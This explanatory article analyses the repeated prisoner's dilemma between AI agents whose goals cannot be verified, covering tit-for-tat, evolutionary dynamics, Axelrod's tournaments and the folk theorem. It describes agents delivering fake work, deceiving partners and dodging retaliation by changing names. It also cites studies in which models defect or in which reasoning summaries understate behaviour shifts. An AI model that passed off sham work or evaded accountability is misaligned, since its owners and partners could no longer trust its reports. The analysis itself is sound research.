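# The prisoner's dilemma between AI agents that cannot verify each other's goals

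## The game, its repetition and what an agent cannot see

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players, each of whom chooses to cooperate or to defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in 1950, usually get credit for it. Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners to explain the game to psychologists. In his story, a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each freedom for testifying against the other.

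The usual explanation for cooperation between self-interested players is that they meet again and can reward or punish each other's conduct. This explanation assumes that the players know a good deal about one another. AI agents, programs that act on an owner's behalf, may know much less. They often cannot inspect the goals or reasoning of another owner's agent, and either agent may deceive the other.

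Suppose one such agent plans delivery routes for a freight company and another forecasts how many parcels a retailer's customers will order. Every week the routing agent plans the retailer's deliveries, the forecasting agent predicts the freight company's load, and no money changes hands. Each can cooperate by doing the job properly, which takes computing time, or defect by sending something worthless that took none, such as last week's answer with a new date. The set-up follows Hofstadter's *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation* (1983), in which a buyer and a dealer who never meet leave closed bags for each other in a forest, and either bag may be empty.

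AI agents with different owners already deal with each other. More than 150 organisations back the Agent2Agent protocol, an open standard through which agents from different vendors delegate work to one another, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026) reports that the cryptocurrency exchange OKX has launched a marketplace where agents hire and pay each other.

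### One round

The standard payoffs, with the routing agent's listed first in each cell, are these:

| | Forecasting agent cooperates | Forecasting agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Routing agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Routing agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the forecasting agent cooperates, the routing agent gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If the forecasting agent defects, the routing agent gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting is better in both cases, so game theorists say it strictly dominates cooperating. The forecasting agent faces the same payoffs and reaches the same conclusion, so each ends up with 1 when each could have had 3. If they took turns defecting, each would alternate between 5 and 0 and average 2.5 a round, which is still less than the 3 from mutual cooperation.

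Mutual defection is also the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies where neither agent can gain by changing only its own. If one agent switches to cooperating while the other keeps defecting, its payoff drops from 1 to 0. In every other outcome, at least one agent can gain by switching to defection. Either agent can go from 3 to 5 by abandoning mutual cooperation, and an agent that is cooperating with a defector can go from 0 to 1.

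The dominance argument requires each player to know only its own payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Hidden goals therefore do no damage in a single round with these payoffs, because there is no cooperation for them to undermine.

### What the payoffs have to contain

All of this holds only if the payoffs already include everything the agent cares about. In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that the story about prisoners obscures the point. Most people care whether an accomplice spends extra years in jail, so their real payoffs differ from the stated ones. Yudkowsky's replacement pits humanity against a paperclip maximiser, an AI that values only the number of paperclips in its own universe. The two compete once for a substance that cures a fatal disease and can also be made into paperclips. Mutual cooperation saves 2 billion people and yields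 2 paperclips, while mutual defection saves 1 billion and yields 1. If only humanity defects, 3 billion people are saved and no paperclips are made. If only the maximiser defects, it gets 3 paperclips and nobody is saved. Few readers will feel that they owe the maximiser a fair share, so their preferences have the order that the game requires. One reader commented under the essay that game theory courses already teach this correctly, but that students mostly misunderstand it.

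The more an agent cares about its partner's payoff, the weaker its incentive to defect. Suppose an agent values its own points plus *w* times its partner's. Against a cooperator, it gets 3 + 3*w* for cooperating and 5 for defecting. Against a defector, it gets 5*w* for cooperating and 1 + *w* for defecting. When *w* is below 1/4, defecting still dominates and the dilemma remains. When *w* is above 2/3, cooperating dominates. Between those values, the agent does best by doing the opposite of what its partner does. At *w* = 1, where a partner's point counts as much as its own, no dilemma remains because mutual cooperation is worth 6 to each agent, one-sided defection 5 and mutual defection 2.

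Some current models act as if their *w* were close to 1. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) placed three frontier language models in a simulated economy where each instance earns credits by completing tasks and shuts down if it cannot pay for its upkeep. In the basic version, Claude Fable 5.1 valued a credit for almost any other model as much as a credit for itself. GPT Sol 5.6 did so only when the prompt described the other model as its own continuation, as a fork of itself or as having similar goals. Two agents with Fable's weighting that played for 5, 3, 1 and 0 credits would not be in a prisoner's dilemma. Perrault and Wilder warn that a change of framing can alter these dispositions dramatically, and a different experiment supports this. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instructed each model to maximise its own points,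 which supplied the selfish payoffs that the theory assumes, and every recent model tested almost always defected in one-shot games. Whether two agents face a dilemma therefore depends on their goals as well as the credits at stake, and neither agent can see the other's goals.

### Many rounds, and a known last one

The freight company and the retailer trade every week. In a repeated game, the same players meet round after round and remember earlier rounds, so either agent can respond next week to a defection this week. The continuation probability, δ, is the chance after each round that another follows. The expected number of rounds is 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.8, the value in Tewolde and colleagues' main experiments, the game lasts five rounds on average. Each agent would then earn an average of 15 points if both always cooperate and 5 if both always defect.

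A strategy for the repeated game is a rule that gives a move after every possible history. Four of them matter most here:

- Always-cooperate cooperates in every round whatever the other player does.
- Always-defect defects in every round whatever the other player does.
- Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move.
- Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects forever.

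Grim trigger is about as old as the game itself. The mathematician John Nash described it in comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment.

Suppose both owners have announced that the exchange will run for exactly ten weeks. In week 10 there are no later rounds to influence, so the agents face the one-round game and both defect. In week 9 each agent knows that the other will defect in week 10 whatever happens now, so neither has a reason to cooperate and both defect again. The same reasoning applies to week 8, week 7 and every earlier week. Each agent earns 10 points over the ten weeks, instead of the 30 it would have earned under steady cooperation. Game theorists call this argument backward induction, and David Hume had already worked through its shortest case. One farmer's corn is ripe today and his neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow. If the neighbour helped today, the first farmer would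 have no reason to return the help tomorrow. The neighbour foresees this and doesn't help, and both lose their harvests.

The argument works even if the agents don't know the exact end date. If both know that the exchange cannot outlast week 500, the argument starts from week 500 and runs back in the same way. A constant δ blocks it because another round is always possible. At δ = 0.8 the chance of reaching round 101 is only about two in ten billion, but no agent ever knows that it is playing the last round. A constant δ is a convenient simplification for most real dealings, where somebody usually has some idea of when they will end. Sometimes only one side does. Hofstadter imagines a buyer who, after years of honest exchange, secretly learns that the dealer is about to die, and is strongly tempted to leave an empty bag. The routing agent would be in the same position if it found out that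 the retailer planned to replace the forecasting agent next month.

Backward induction also depends heavily on what the agents know about each other. In week 10 the routing agent defects because of its own payoffs alone. In week 9 it defects because it is sure that the forecasting agent is self-interested and will defect in week 10 whatever happens. In week 8 it has to be sure that the forecasting agent is equally sure about the routing agent. Defection in week 1 requires nine such layers of certainty. A small doubt about the other agent's goals can undermine the argument, and cooperation may then last until close to the end. Experiments show a similar pattern in people, who play long games of fixed length much as they play games of uncertain length, except in the final few rounds.

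When the end is uncertain and δ is high enough, cooperation can be an equilibrium, because a player who defects loses more from the retaliation that follows than it gains by defecting. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium too. Which one the players reach depends on what each expects the other to do. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) makes this point about games between a person and an AI.

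### Four things an agent may be unable to observe

An agent's expectations depend on what it can find out. It may be unable to see the other agent's past actions, goals or decision procedure, or to tell whether the other agent's statements are true.

In game theory, monitoring is what a player learns about the other's past actions. The textbook repeated game assumes perfect monitoring, meaning that after every round each player sees exactly what the other did. Services are seldom that transparent. If a forecast turns out 30% too high, the forecasting agent may have sent junk, or it may have done honest work in an unusual week. The routing agent needs to know which happened to play tit-for-tat properly, because that strategy copies the other player's last move.

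Seeing every past action does not reveal an agent's goals. An agent's type is the set of private facts, above all its goals, that determine how it values outcomes. One forecasting agent may value a long partnership while another plans to cheat in the busiest week of the year, but both send the same good forecasts until then. An agent's goals are unverifiable when others can infer them only from what it does and says, which an agent with different goals could imitate. Perrault and Wilder faced this problem in their simulation, where models could cooperate out of concern for each other, because they shared goals, or to protect their reputations. They had to change the incentives to separate these motives. When they told the models that future partners would see their decisions, GPT Sol 5.6 gave away more credits and Claude Fable 5.1 changed little. A trading partner that sees an agent only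 under public scrutiny cannot make this comparison.

Hidden goals can matter even in a single round if one agent's best move depends on the other's. Suppose the retailer fines its forecasting agent for defecting on a cooperator, cutting its payoff for that move from 5 to 2. The forecasting agent now does best by matching the routing agent's move. Cooperating gets it 3 rather than 2 if the routing agent cooperates, and defecting gets it 1 rather than 0 if the routing agent defects. To choose well, it must predict that move, which requires some idea of what the routing agent wants. If it knows that the routing agent still has the standard payoffs, it will expect a defection and defect too, despite the fine.

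An agent's decision procedure, which may be program code or a language model's weights and reasoning, turns its goals and observations into a move. Goals do not determine the procedure. Two entirely self-interested agents, one playing tit-for-tat and the other grim trigger, will cooperate with each other indefinitely and look identical. Only a defection, perhaps an accidental one, would expose the difference, since tit-for-tat can return to cooperation and grim trigger never does. In some cases, an agent that knows its partner's procedure does not need to know its goals. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe a program that reads its partner's code and cooperates if that code is identical to its own, without any information about its partner's goals. Language models are harder to read. Their written reasoning gives some access to how they decide, but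 Perrault and Wilder found several shifts in GPT Sol 5.6's behaviour that its reasoning summaries understated or barely showed.

The forecasting agent can make claims about any of these things. It may say that it did last week's work in full, that it values the partnership, that it runs tit-for-tat, or that it will deliver a proper forecast on Monday. But a forecasting agent that plans to cheat has every reason to say the same, so these claims help the routing agent only if something besides the sender's word supports them.

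Existing infrastructure leaves most of this hidden, partly on purpose. The Agent2Agent protocol lets agents work together without revealing their memory or internal logic. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* lists this opacity as a benefit because it protects private data and intellectual property. Agents find one another through agent cards, which are structured descriptions of what an agent can do and how to reach it. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that the March 2026 version of the protocol added cryptographic signatures to these cards. A signature helps the routing agent confirm that this week's partner is the one that cheated it last week, which it must know in order to retaliate. The signature doesn't show what the partner wants, how it decides or whether the description on its card is accurate.

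Each route to cooperation depends on different parts of this information. Retaliation seems to need little more than a record of past actions. An agent that counts on its partner's goodwill has to be right about the partner's goals, and one that relies on a promise needs a reason to believe it. A program that bases its move on its partner's code has to be able to read that code and know that the partner will actually run it. Which of the four things does each route need, and how much cooperation remains when an agent cannot observe it?

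## Always cooperating, and why others exploit it

The simplest cooperative strategy is to cooperate every time. A forecasting agent that always cooperates sends a proper forecast every week and never checks what it gets back, so it behaves the same whether or not it can observe its partner's actions, goals, code or honesty. Two such agents get the full benefit of steady cooperation. At δ = 0.9, an exchange lasts on average ten rounds and earns each agent an average of 30 points.

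They are not in equilibrium, though. Nothing the routing agent does affects an always-cooperator's next move, so each round is just the one-round game against a cooperator, in which defecting pays 5 and cooperating pays 3. The best reply is to defect every time. That raises the routing agent's total from 30 to 50 and cuts the forecasting agent's to 0. These are the expected totals at δ = 0.9, with the row strategy's listed first:

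| | Always-cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Always-defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always-cooperate** | 30, 30 | 30, 30 | 0, 50 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 30, 30 | 30, 30 | 9, 14 |
| **Always-defect** | 50, 0 | 14, 9 | 10, 10 |

Against tit-for-tat, always-defect gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the nine further rounds expected, for an expected total of 14. Tit-for-tat gets 0 in the first round and the same nine points after that. Two tit-for-tat players can be in equilibrium if δ is high enough, but two always-cooperators are not in equilibrium at any δ.

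An always-cooperator and a tit-for-tat player make identical moves as long as nobody defects, so an exploiter has to defect to tell them apart. The routing agent can do this by defecting in round 1, cooperating in round 2 and checking whether its partner defects in that round. If the partner does, the routing agent cooperates from then on; otherwise it defects in every later round. Against tit-for-tat, the routing agent can expect 29.3 points from this test, only 0.7 less than from steady cooperation. Against an always-cooperator, it can expect 48.2, a gain of 18.2. The test raises its expected score if the chance that the partner always cooperates exceeds 0.7/18.9, or 1 in 27. Hiding its code therefore gives an always-cooperator very little protection.

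### How always-cooperators spread among retaliators

Suppose many companies run such agents, the agents meet at random, and owners tend to copy the agents that earn the most. Evolutionary game theory studies populations like this. García and Traulsen (2012) explain in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* that selection can represent the imitation of successful strategies, and mutation can represent a copying mistake or a deliberate experiment.

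If every agent in a population plays tit-for-tat and one owner switches to always-cooperate, every exchange still pays 30 to each side. Neither strategy earns more than the other, so the share of always-cooperators rises and falls by chance, which biologists call neutral drift. For example, a retailer whose forecasting agent has never had to retaliate might delete the checking code to save computing time, and its results would not change.

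The change matters when a defector turns up. Let *a* be the share of the population that always cooperates, with everyone else playing tit-for-tat. A rare always-defector earns 50 from the first group and 14 from the second, so on average it gets

50*a* + 14(1 − *a*) = 14 + 36*a*.

The other agents rarely meet the defector and still earn about 30. The defector earns more than they do when 36*a* > 16, that is, when more than 4/9 of the population always cooperates. For other values of δ, the threshold is 1 − 1/(2δ). Longer exchanges raise the threshold, but never above one half. For a defector that tests its partners, the threshold is much lower, at 1/27, by the same calculation as for the routing agent's test.

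### From defection to cooperation and back

*Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005) models the three strategies in a finite population. Strategies that earn more spread, and rare mutations switch a player to either of the other two strategies with equal probability. The model subtracts a small amount from tit-for-tat's payoff for the complexity of keeping track of what the partner did. Always-cooperate therefore earns slightly more than tit-for-tat whenever defectors are absent, so it no longer depends on luck to spread. The population cycled from always-defect to tit-for-tat, then to always-cooperate, and back to always-defect.

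A population of defectors can shift to tit-for-tat, even though a lone tit-for-tat player among them earns 9 while they earn 10 from each other. Two tit-for-tat players that meet earn 30 each. If *y* is their share of the population, and the complexity cost is left out, tit-for-tat players average 9 + 21*y* and defectors average 10 + 4*y*. Tit-for-tat players therefore earn more once *y* exceeds 1/17, which can happen by chance in a small population.

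Always-defect is the model's only strict equilibrium, meaning the only strategy where, if everyone plays it, anyone who switches alone gets a lower payoff. Imhof and colleagues found that the population's average makeup over time can still be concentrated entirely on tit-for-tat. Fudenberg and Imhof later proved a similar result in *Monotone imitation dynamics in large populations* (2008), without the complexity cost and with a fourth strategy, win-stay, lose-shift. This strategy cooperates first, then repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and changes it after a payoff of 1 or 0. With the standard payoffs and rare mutations, the population plays tit-for-tat nearly all of the time, provided that exchanges are long and the population is neither too small nor too large.

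Larger populations have more trouble escaping defection, because tit-for-tat players must make up a certain share of the population first. When exchanges last ten rounds, that share is 1/17. In a population of 10,000, this is almost 600 agents, and chance alone will practically never produce that many tit-for-tat players at once. Fudenberg and Imhof showed that for any fixed number of rounds, a large enough population spends nearly all its time in defection. Longer exchanges lower the threshold, which falls to 1/197 at a hundred rounds.

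Mistakes also favour defection. In *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016) modelled 100 players in an endlessly repeated game who do the opposite of what they intend in 1% of their moves. The possible strategies were always-cooperate, always-defect, tit-for-tat and doing the reverse of the partner's last move. The population spent 61.9% of its time in always-defect. A single tit-for-tat player had a probability of 0.013 of taking over a population of defectors, barely more than the 0.01 expected if payoffs made no difference. Baek and colleagues attribute the result to the number of newcomers each strategy needs to gain an advantage. Tit-for-tat needs two players among defectors, but always-cooperate needs only one among error-prone tit-for-tat players, and always-defect needs only one among always-cooperators.

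Some strategies keep always-cooperators out by exploiting them. If a win-stay, lose-shift player defects by accident on an always-cooperator, it gets the highest payoff, so it keeps defecting. The always-cooperators then score lower and cannot spread by drift. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, found that in a large population with errors, always-defect wins when its only rivals are always-cooperate and tit-for-tat. When they added win-stay, lose-shift, it won instead, as long as the benefit of receiving cooperation was more than twice the cost of giving it. The standard payoffs are borderline for this result, because an always-defector averages 3 a round against win-stay, lose-shift, the same as two cooperators get from each other.

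García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, argue that the three-strategy model behind these time averages is biased toward cooperation, since two of its three strategies cooperate with each other. Even if payoffs hardly mattered, the population would spend two thirds of its time cooperating. Adding the remaining strategies that respond to a partner's last move lowered cooperation modestly. They also doubt that the algorithms of commercial agents will ever be fully transparent, and without that transparency it is hard to list every strategy that might invade.

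Which strategy succeeds also depends on how strategies mutate. In their 2012 paper, García and Traulsen described each strategy by three choices: its first move, its reply to cooperation and its reply to defection. When a mutation could change only one choice at a time, tit-for-tat came out on top under a much narrower range of conditions than when every strategy was equally easy to reach. A tit-for-tat player becomes an always-cooperator through one change, while an always-defector needs two to become a tit-for-tat player. If anything, software seems closer to this one-change-at-a-time model.

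The order of the steps is more robust than the time spent at each. In *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2014) used the standard payoffs, an infinitely large population and a small cost for playing tit-for-tat. Without mutation, defectors took over permanently. The researchers then tested each of the six possible mutations from one strategy to another, one at a time. Each produced lasting cycles for some mutation rates and costs, and the cycles always followed the same order.

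### Leaving retaliation to others

Always-cooperators do well among tit-for-tat players because the tit-for-tat players retaliate, which keeps defectors from thriving. An always-cooperator is a second-order free rider. Unlike an ordinary free rider, it cooperates, but it leaves the burden of punishing defectors to others.

Suppose that checking a partner's work lowers an agent's score by *k* points over an exchange, and that a share *x* of the population always defects. Before that deduction, tit-for-tat earns 9 from each defector it meets and always-cooperate earns 0, while both earn 30 from everyone else. Always-cooperate skips the checks, so it scores higher whenever 9*x* is less than *k*. If *k* is 0.45, it does better as long as fewer than one agent in twenty defects. When retaliators keep defectors rare, each owner therefore has less reason to use an agent that retaliates.

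The same thing happens in a group game that García and Traulsen also studied. Players can pay into a pot that is multiplied and shared among the participants, take part without paying (defect), or stay out for a fixed payoff. Some of those who pay in are punishers, who spend more to fine each defector. When nobody defects, punishers have no one to fine, so they earn the same as contributors who never punish. The non-punishers can then spread by drift, after which defectors invade.

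One remedy is to punish contributors who fail to punish defectors, but this also burdens whoever does it, and contributors who leave it to others are free riding again. It also requires knowing which contributors would punish a defector, and nobody can tell that from their conduct while everyone is contributing. For example, the routing agent can't tell from ten good forecasts in a row whether the forecasting agent that sent them would have retaliated against a bad one.

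### The case for cooperating anyway

Unconditional cooperation still has an advantage when agents make mistakes, because retaliation then lowers payoffs. In an endless game between two tit-for-tat players, one accidental defection starts a run of alternating retaliation that lasts until another accident changes it. The pair averages a quarter of the sum of the four payoffs, as Imhof and colleagues note in their 2007 paper. Here that is 2.25 points a round, however rare the mistakes are. Two always-cooperators that err in 1% of their moves average 2.99.

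Shorter exchanges leave less time for feuds. At δ = 0.9 and with the same error rate, a tit-for-tat player among its own kind earns about 29.0 points in total, and an always-cooperator among tit-for-tat players earns about 29.6. This advantage of about 0.6 points is small compared with the 30 points an always-cooperator loses whenever it meets a defector instead of a cooperator.

Defectors can also pass off deliberate defection as a mistake. If the forecasting agent forgives every bad delivery plan because it may have been an accident, the routing agent can send bad plans on purpose. The donation game shows how much forgiveness is safe. In each round, a cooperator gives up *c* to provide its partner with a larger benefit *b*, while a defector gives up and provides nothing. If an agent forgives a defection with probability *q*, a partner that defects once in a long exchange saves *c* now and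 loses *b* in the next round with probability 1 − *q*. The partner therefore gains by defecting when *q* is greater than 1 − *c*/*b*. Generous tit-for-tat, another of the strategies in Baek and colleagues' study, forgives at exactly that rate. Always-cooperate has *q* = 1, which is above this threshold whenever *c* is positive. The argument from mistakes supports some forgiveness, but an agent that cannot tell accidents from cheating still has to retaliate part of the time.

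Always-cooperators can also prosper without retaliating if they mostly meet each other, a pattern called assortment. Let *r* be the amount by which a cooperator's chance of meeting a cooperator exceeds a defector's chance of doing so. When partners meet at random, *r* is 0. When each kind meets only its own, *r* is 1. If a defector meets a cooperator with probability *m*, a cooperator does so with probability *m* + *r*. In each round of the donation game the defector then earns *bm* on average and the cooperator earns *b*(*m* + *r*) − *c*. The difference is *br* − *c*, so cooperators do better when

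*r* > *c*/*b*.

If an agent gives up 1 point to make a forecast worth 4 to its recipient, *r* has to be above 1/4. Biologists call this condition Hamilton's rule, where *r* is the genetic relatedness between the giver and the recipient. The standard payoffs do not form a donation game, and they require a higher *r*. A few always-cooperators among defectors do better than the defectors only if *r* is above 1/3. In a population made up almost entirely of always-cooperators, *r* must be above 1/2 to keep defectors from gaining an advantage.

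The outcome now depends on where *r* comes from. Suppose that cooperative agents recognise each other by a label on their agent cards and deal mainly with agents that carry it. A defector that copies the label meets cooperators exactly as often as they meet each other. *r* is then 0 between these defectors and the cooperators, so the defectors earn *c* more in every round, however strongly agents favour partners with the label. The signatures on agent cards don't prevent this, because they confirm only who an agent is.

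Assortment can work despite deception if defectors cannot pay or fake their way into the group. For example, a company that runs both agents in an exchange can arrange for them to meet. Copies of one program that meet only each other have an *r* of 1, but an agent that has to check whether it faces a copy is no longer cooperating unconditionally. An agent that avoids partners with a bad record is also cooperating conditionally. Refusing to deal with a known defector is a form of retaliation, and it requires information about past actions, which an always-cooperator does not use.

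Under the standard payoffs, always cooperating is an equilibrium between two agents that each value the other's points at more than 2/3 of their own, as Claude Fable 5.1 did with credits in Perrault and Wilder's simulation. Being deceived by a partner does not weaken this motive to cooperate. An agent that values both sides' points equally has no reason to stop even after it discovers that its partner always defects, because cooperating throughout gives the pair a total of 50 points, while tit-for-tat would give them 23.

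An agent that always cooperates still ends up with 0 points, while the defector gets 50. If owners copy the agents that earn most, they will copy the defector. García and Traulsen (2025) make a related point about humans, that concern for others may explain why people cooperate but not how such concern could have evolved. An agent that cared about everyone in the population, not just its current partner, would have reason to retaliate, because a defector that prospers goes on to exploit others.

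An agent that always cooperates because it cares about its partner's payoff is at a further disadvantage if the partner knows this. Retaliating would make the outcome worse by the agent's own standards, so the partner has no reason to fear retaliation. If the agent's goals are hidden, the partner may mistake it for a tit-for-tat player and cooperate. This protection lasts only until the partner defects once and sees that the agent doesn't retaliate.

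## Tit-for-tat and cooperation enforced by conduct

A partner that defects to test a tit-for-tat player can't keep exploiting it, as it could an always-cooperator. If the forecasting agent sends junk this week, the routing agent sends junk next week. Its reply depends only on what its partner did, so it doesn't need to know whether the partner was greedy, badly programmed or under orders. The main positive result for agents with hidden goals is that retaliation can make cooperation the best policy for a self-interested partner, even when nobody can inspect that partner.

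Tit-for-tat can even work between enemies. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod describes tacit truces in the First World War. Neither side thought the other wished it well, but units that faced each other for months held their fire as long as the other side did. A British officer recalled that the French troops in one sector answered every incoming shot with two, but never shot first.

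Tit-for-tat also limits the damage when an agent misjudges its partner. Suppose the forecasting agent defects on a cooperating routing agent and goes 5 points ahead. The routing agent then defects until its partner cooperates, and it regains the 5 points in that round. Tit-for-tat therefore never trails by more than 5 points, however long the exchange lasts. It does worst against a partner that always defects. At δ = 0.9, it then gets an expected 9 points, while defecting throughout would have guaranteed an expected 10. So an agent that plays tit-for-tat with a stranger risks one expected point, whatever the stranger's goals. If the stranger also plays tit-for-tat, the agent gets an expected 30 points instead of the 14 it would get by always defecting.

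### Axelrod's tournaments

Tit-for-tat owes much of its fame to two computer tournaments that Axelrod ran around 1980 with the standard payoffs. Game theorists from several disciplines submitted 14 programs to the first one. Each program played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. It could use the whole history of the match to choose its next move. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto, was the simplest entry and had the highest average score.

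Axelrod circulated the results and invited entries for a second tournament. He received 62 from six countries, most of them from computer hobbyists. Each match now had a 0.00346 chance of ending after every move, so that no program could plan for a known last round. Rapoport entered tit-for-tat again, and it won again.

Tit-for-tat won the tournament without outscoring any opponent, since it can at best tie. It had the highest average score because it earned close to 3 points a round against most programs, while more aggressive programs got stuck in repeated retaliation. Axelrod credited four properties: tit-for-tat never defects first, it retaliates, it returns to cooperation when the other side does, and other programs can easily identify its strategy. One entry, Tester, defected early to check whether its opponent would retaliate. Against tit-for-tat, it quickly went back to cooperating.

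Tit-for-tat might not have won Axelrod's second tournament if the random numbers had been different. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving Fortran code of the entries to run again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the repetitions. A more elaborate variant by Otto Borufsen, which checks every 25 rounds whether its opponent looks random or hostile, won 31%.

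Tit-for-tat's success depends more on the other entrants than on luck. Programs in the second tournament cooperated in 75% of their moves. Knight and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the entrants had seen tit-for-tat win and many wrote programs that would cooperate with it. Tit-for-tat is hard to beat among such programs. When the researchers added one to four newer strategies, it still won 61% to 85% of the time. It did far worse in a tournament of 272 strategies that included all the original entries. Computers had trained eleven of the top thirteen strategies, and the best original entry, Borufsen's, came 16th. The leaders cooperated with each other and appeared to exploit weaker programs. Tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won even the first tournament if anyone had entered it.

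The tournaments also left out hidden goals. The programs could not read each other's code, but every author knew that all the others wanted points from the same payoff table. The contests therefore tested whether reciprocity works among strangers who know each other's aims but not their methods.

### How likely the next round must be

Whether retaliation deters a selfish partner depends on δ. The calculation is simplest for grim trigger. Against it, an agent that always cooperates expects 3/(1 − δ) points. An agent that defects gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, which comes to 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

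3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, that is, when δ ≥ 1/2.

Nash had already noted this equilibrium, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Tit-for-tat is easier to exploit, because it forgives. A partner can defect, accept one round of punishment while cooperating, and then defect again. Each such defection gains 2 points now and costs 3 in the next round, when the partner gets 0 where it could have had 3. It doesn't pay if 3δ ≥ 2, so tit-for-tat needs a δ of at least 2/3. No cleverer plan can do better than these. Tit-for-tat remembers one move, which means that its partner only ever faces two situations: tit-for-tat is about to cooperate, or it is about to defect. A best reply can make the same choice whenever the same situation comes up, and this leaves cooperating throughout, defecting throughout and alternating between defection and cooperation. Their expected totals against tit-for-tat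 are:

| δ | Cooperate throughout | Alternate, defecting first | Defect throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 5.21 | 5.25 |
| 0.4 | 5.00 | 5.95 | 5.67 |
| 0.6 | 7.50 | 7.81 | 6.50 |
| 0.9 | 30.00 | 26.32 | 14.00 |

For other payoffs, suppose the agent that might defect gets T for defecting on a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector. Grim trigger then sustains cooperation only if δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), and tit-for-tat also requires δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S). A retaliating agent can deter defection without knowing these payoffs, but it has to know them to predict whether its threat will work.

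Grim trigger can deter defection in shorter exchanges than tit-for-tat can, but a partner that cannot see which strategy it faces may defect once to find out. At δ = 0.9, the partner loses 0.7 points by testing tit-for-tat this way, and cooperation resumes. It loses at least 16 points by testing grim trigger, and if it then defects for good, the grim-trigger player gets 9 points instead of 30. A severe threat is useful only if the other side knows about it beforehand, and an agent with a hidden decision procedure has no easy way to make it known.

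### The folk theorem and its unwelcome equilibria

Grim trigger and tit-for-tat are two of a very large number of ways to sustain cooperation. An agent can always secure 1 point a round by defecting, so no equilibrium can leave it with a lower average. Under the folk theorem, so named because game theorists knew it before anyone had published it, almost nothing else is ruled out. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a strong version for two players. If δ is close enough to 1, some equilibrium yields any given pair of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives each player more than the other can hold it down to.

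Many of these equilibria divide the benefits of cooperation unfairly. Suppose the routing agent cooperates every week, the forecasting agent defects every second week, and both will defect forever if either departs from the pattern. At δ = 0.9, and starting in a week when both cooperate, the forecasting agent expects 39.5 points and the routing agent 15.8. The routing agent still has no better option, since it would get at most 14 by breaking the pattern.

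Some arrangements are stable even when δ is too low for steady cooperation. For example, two agents can take turns defecting on each other, again under the threat of permanent defection, and this is an equilibrium when δ is at least 1/4.

The strong version of the theorem also requires punishment to be in the punisher's own interest. Tit-for-tat often fails this condition. Suppose the forecasting agent has just defected, δ is 0.9, and the routing agent expects its partner to play tit-for-tat from now on. If the routing agent retaliates, the two alternate defections, which is worth 26.3 points to it. If it keeps cooperating, it gets 30. A forecasting agent that works this out may doubt that the routing agent will retaliate. Grim trigger meets the condition, because once both agents defect for good, neither gains by cooperating alone. So does a milder rule under which any defection leads to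 two weeks of mutual defection and then a return to cooperation. A cheat gains 2 points and loses 2 in each punishment week, so the rule deters when 2δ + 2δ² ≥ 2, which is true for any δ above about 0.62. A program that retaliates automatically avoids the problem, but its partner can't read the program and may have to suffer retaliation before it is convinced.

Permanent mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every δ. If the forecasting agent will defect whatever happens, the routing agent only loses by cooperating. As a result, when goals are hidden, conduct alone can't show whether an agent that defects week after week is hostile or would reciprocate but expects the other agent to defect.

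Axelrod showed that a few tit-for-tat players can start cooperation in a large population of defectors if they deal with each other often enough. At δ = 0.9, they outscore the defectors once more than 1/21 of their exchanges are with each other. When exchanges last as long as those in the second tournament, one in a thousand is enough. Axelrod thought that reciprocators could then resist less cooperative strategies, so that the process worked like a ratchet. That was too optimistic, because always-cooperators easily drift into a population of reciprocators and let defectors back in.

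### What retaliation takes for granted

The δ thresholds depend on each agent seeing what the other did. If the routing agent can't tell a junk forecast from bad luck, it may punish honest forecasts and fail to punish real cheating.

An agent playing tit-for-tat must also recognise its partner the next time they meet. Axelrod assumes that it can, and that neither player can walk away. Software agents can fairly easily change their names or leave. Suppose the forecasting agent can return under a new name for a fee worth *f* points, and the routing agent cooperates with every newcomer. The forecasting agent gains 2 points by defecting. It would then lose 3 points in a round of punishment to regain cooperation under its old name, so it prefers a new name whenever *f* is below 3. Defecting and changing names leaves it better off if δ*f* is less than 2, which at δ = 0.9 means a fee below about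 2.2. A signed agent card doesn't stop an agent that has defected from registering under a new name.

The threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation only if neither agent knows which round will be the last, because the threat has no force when no rounds remain.

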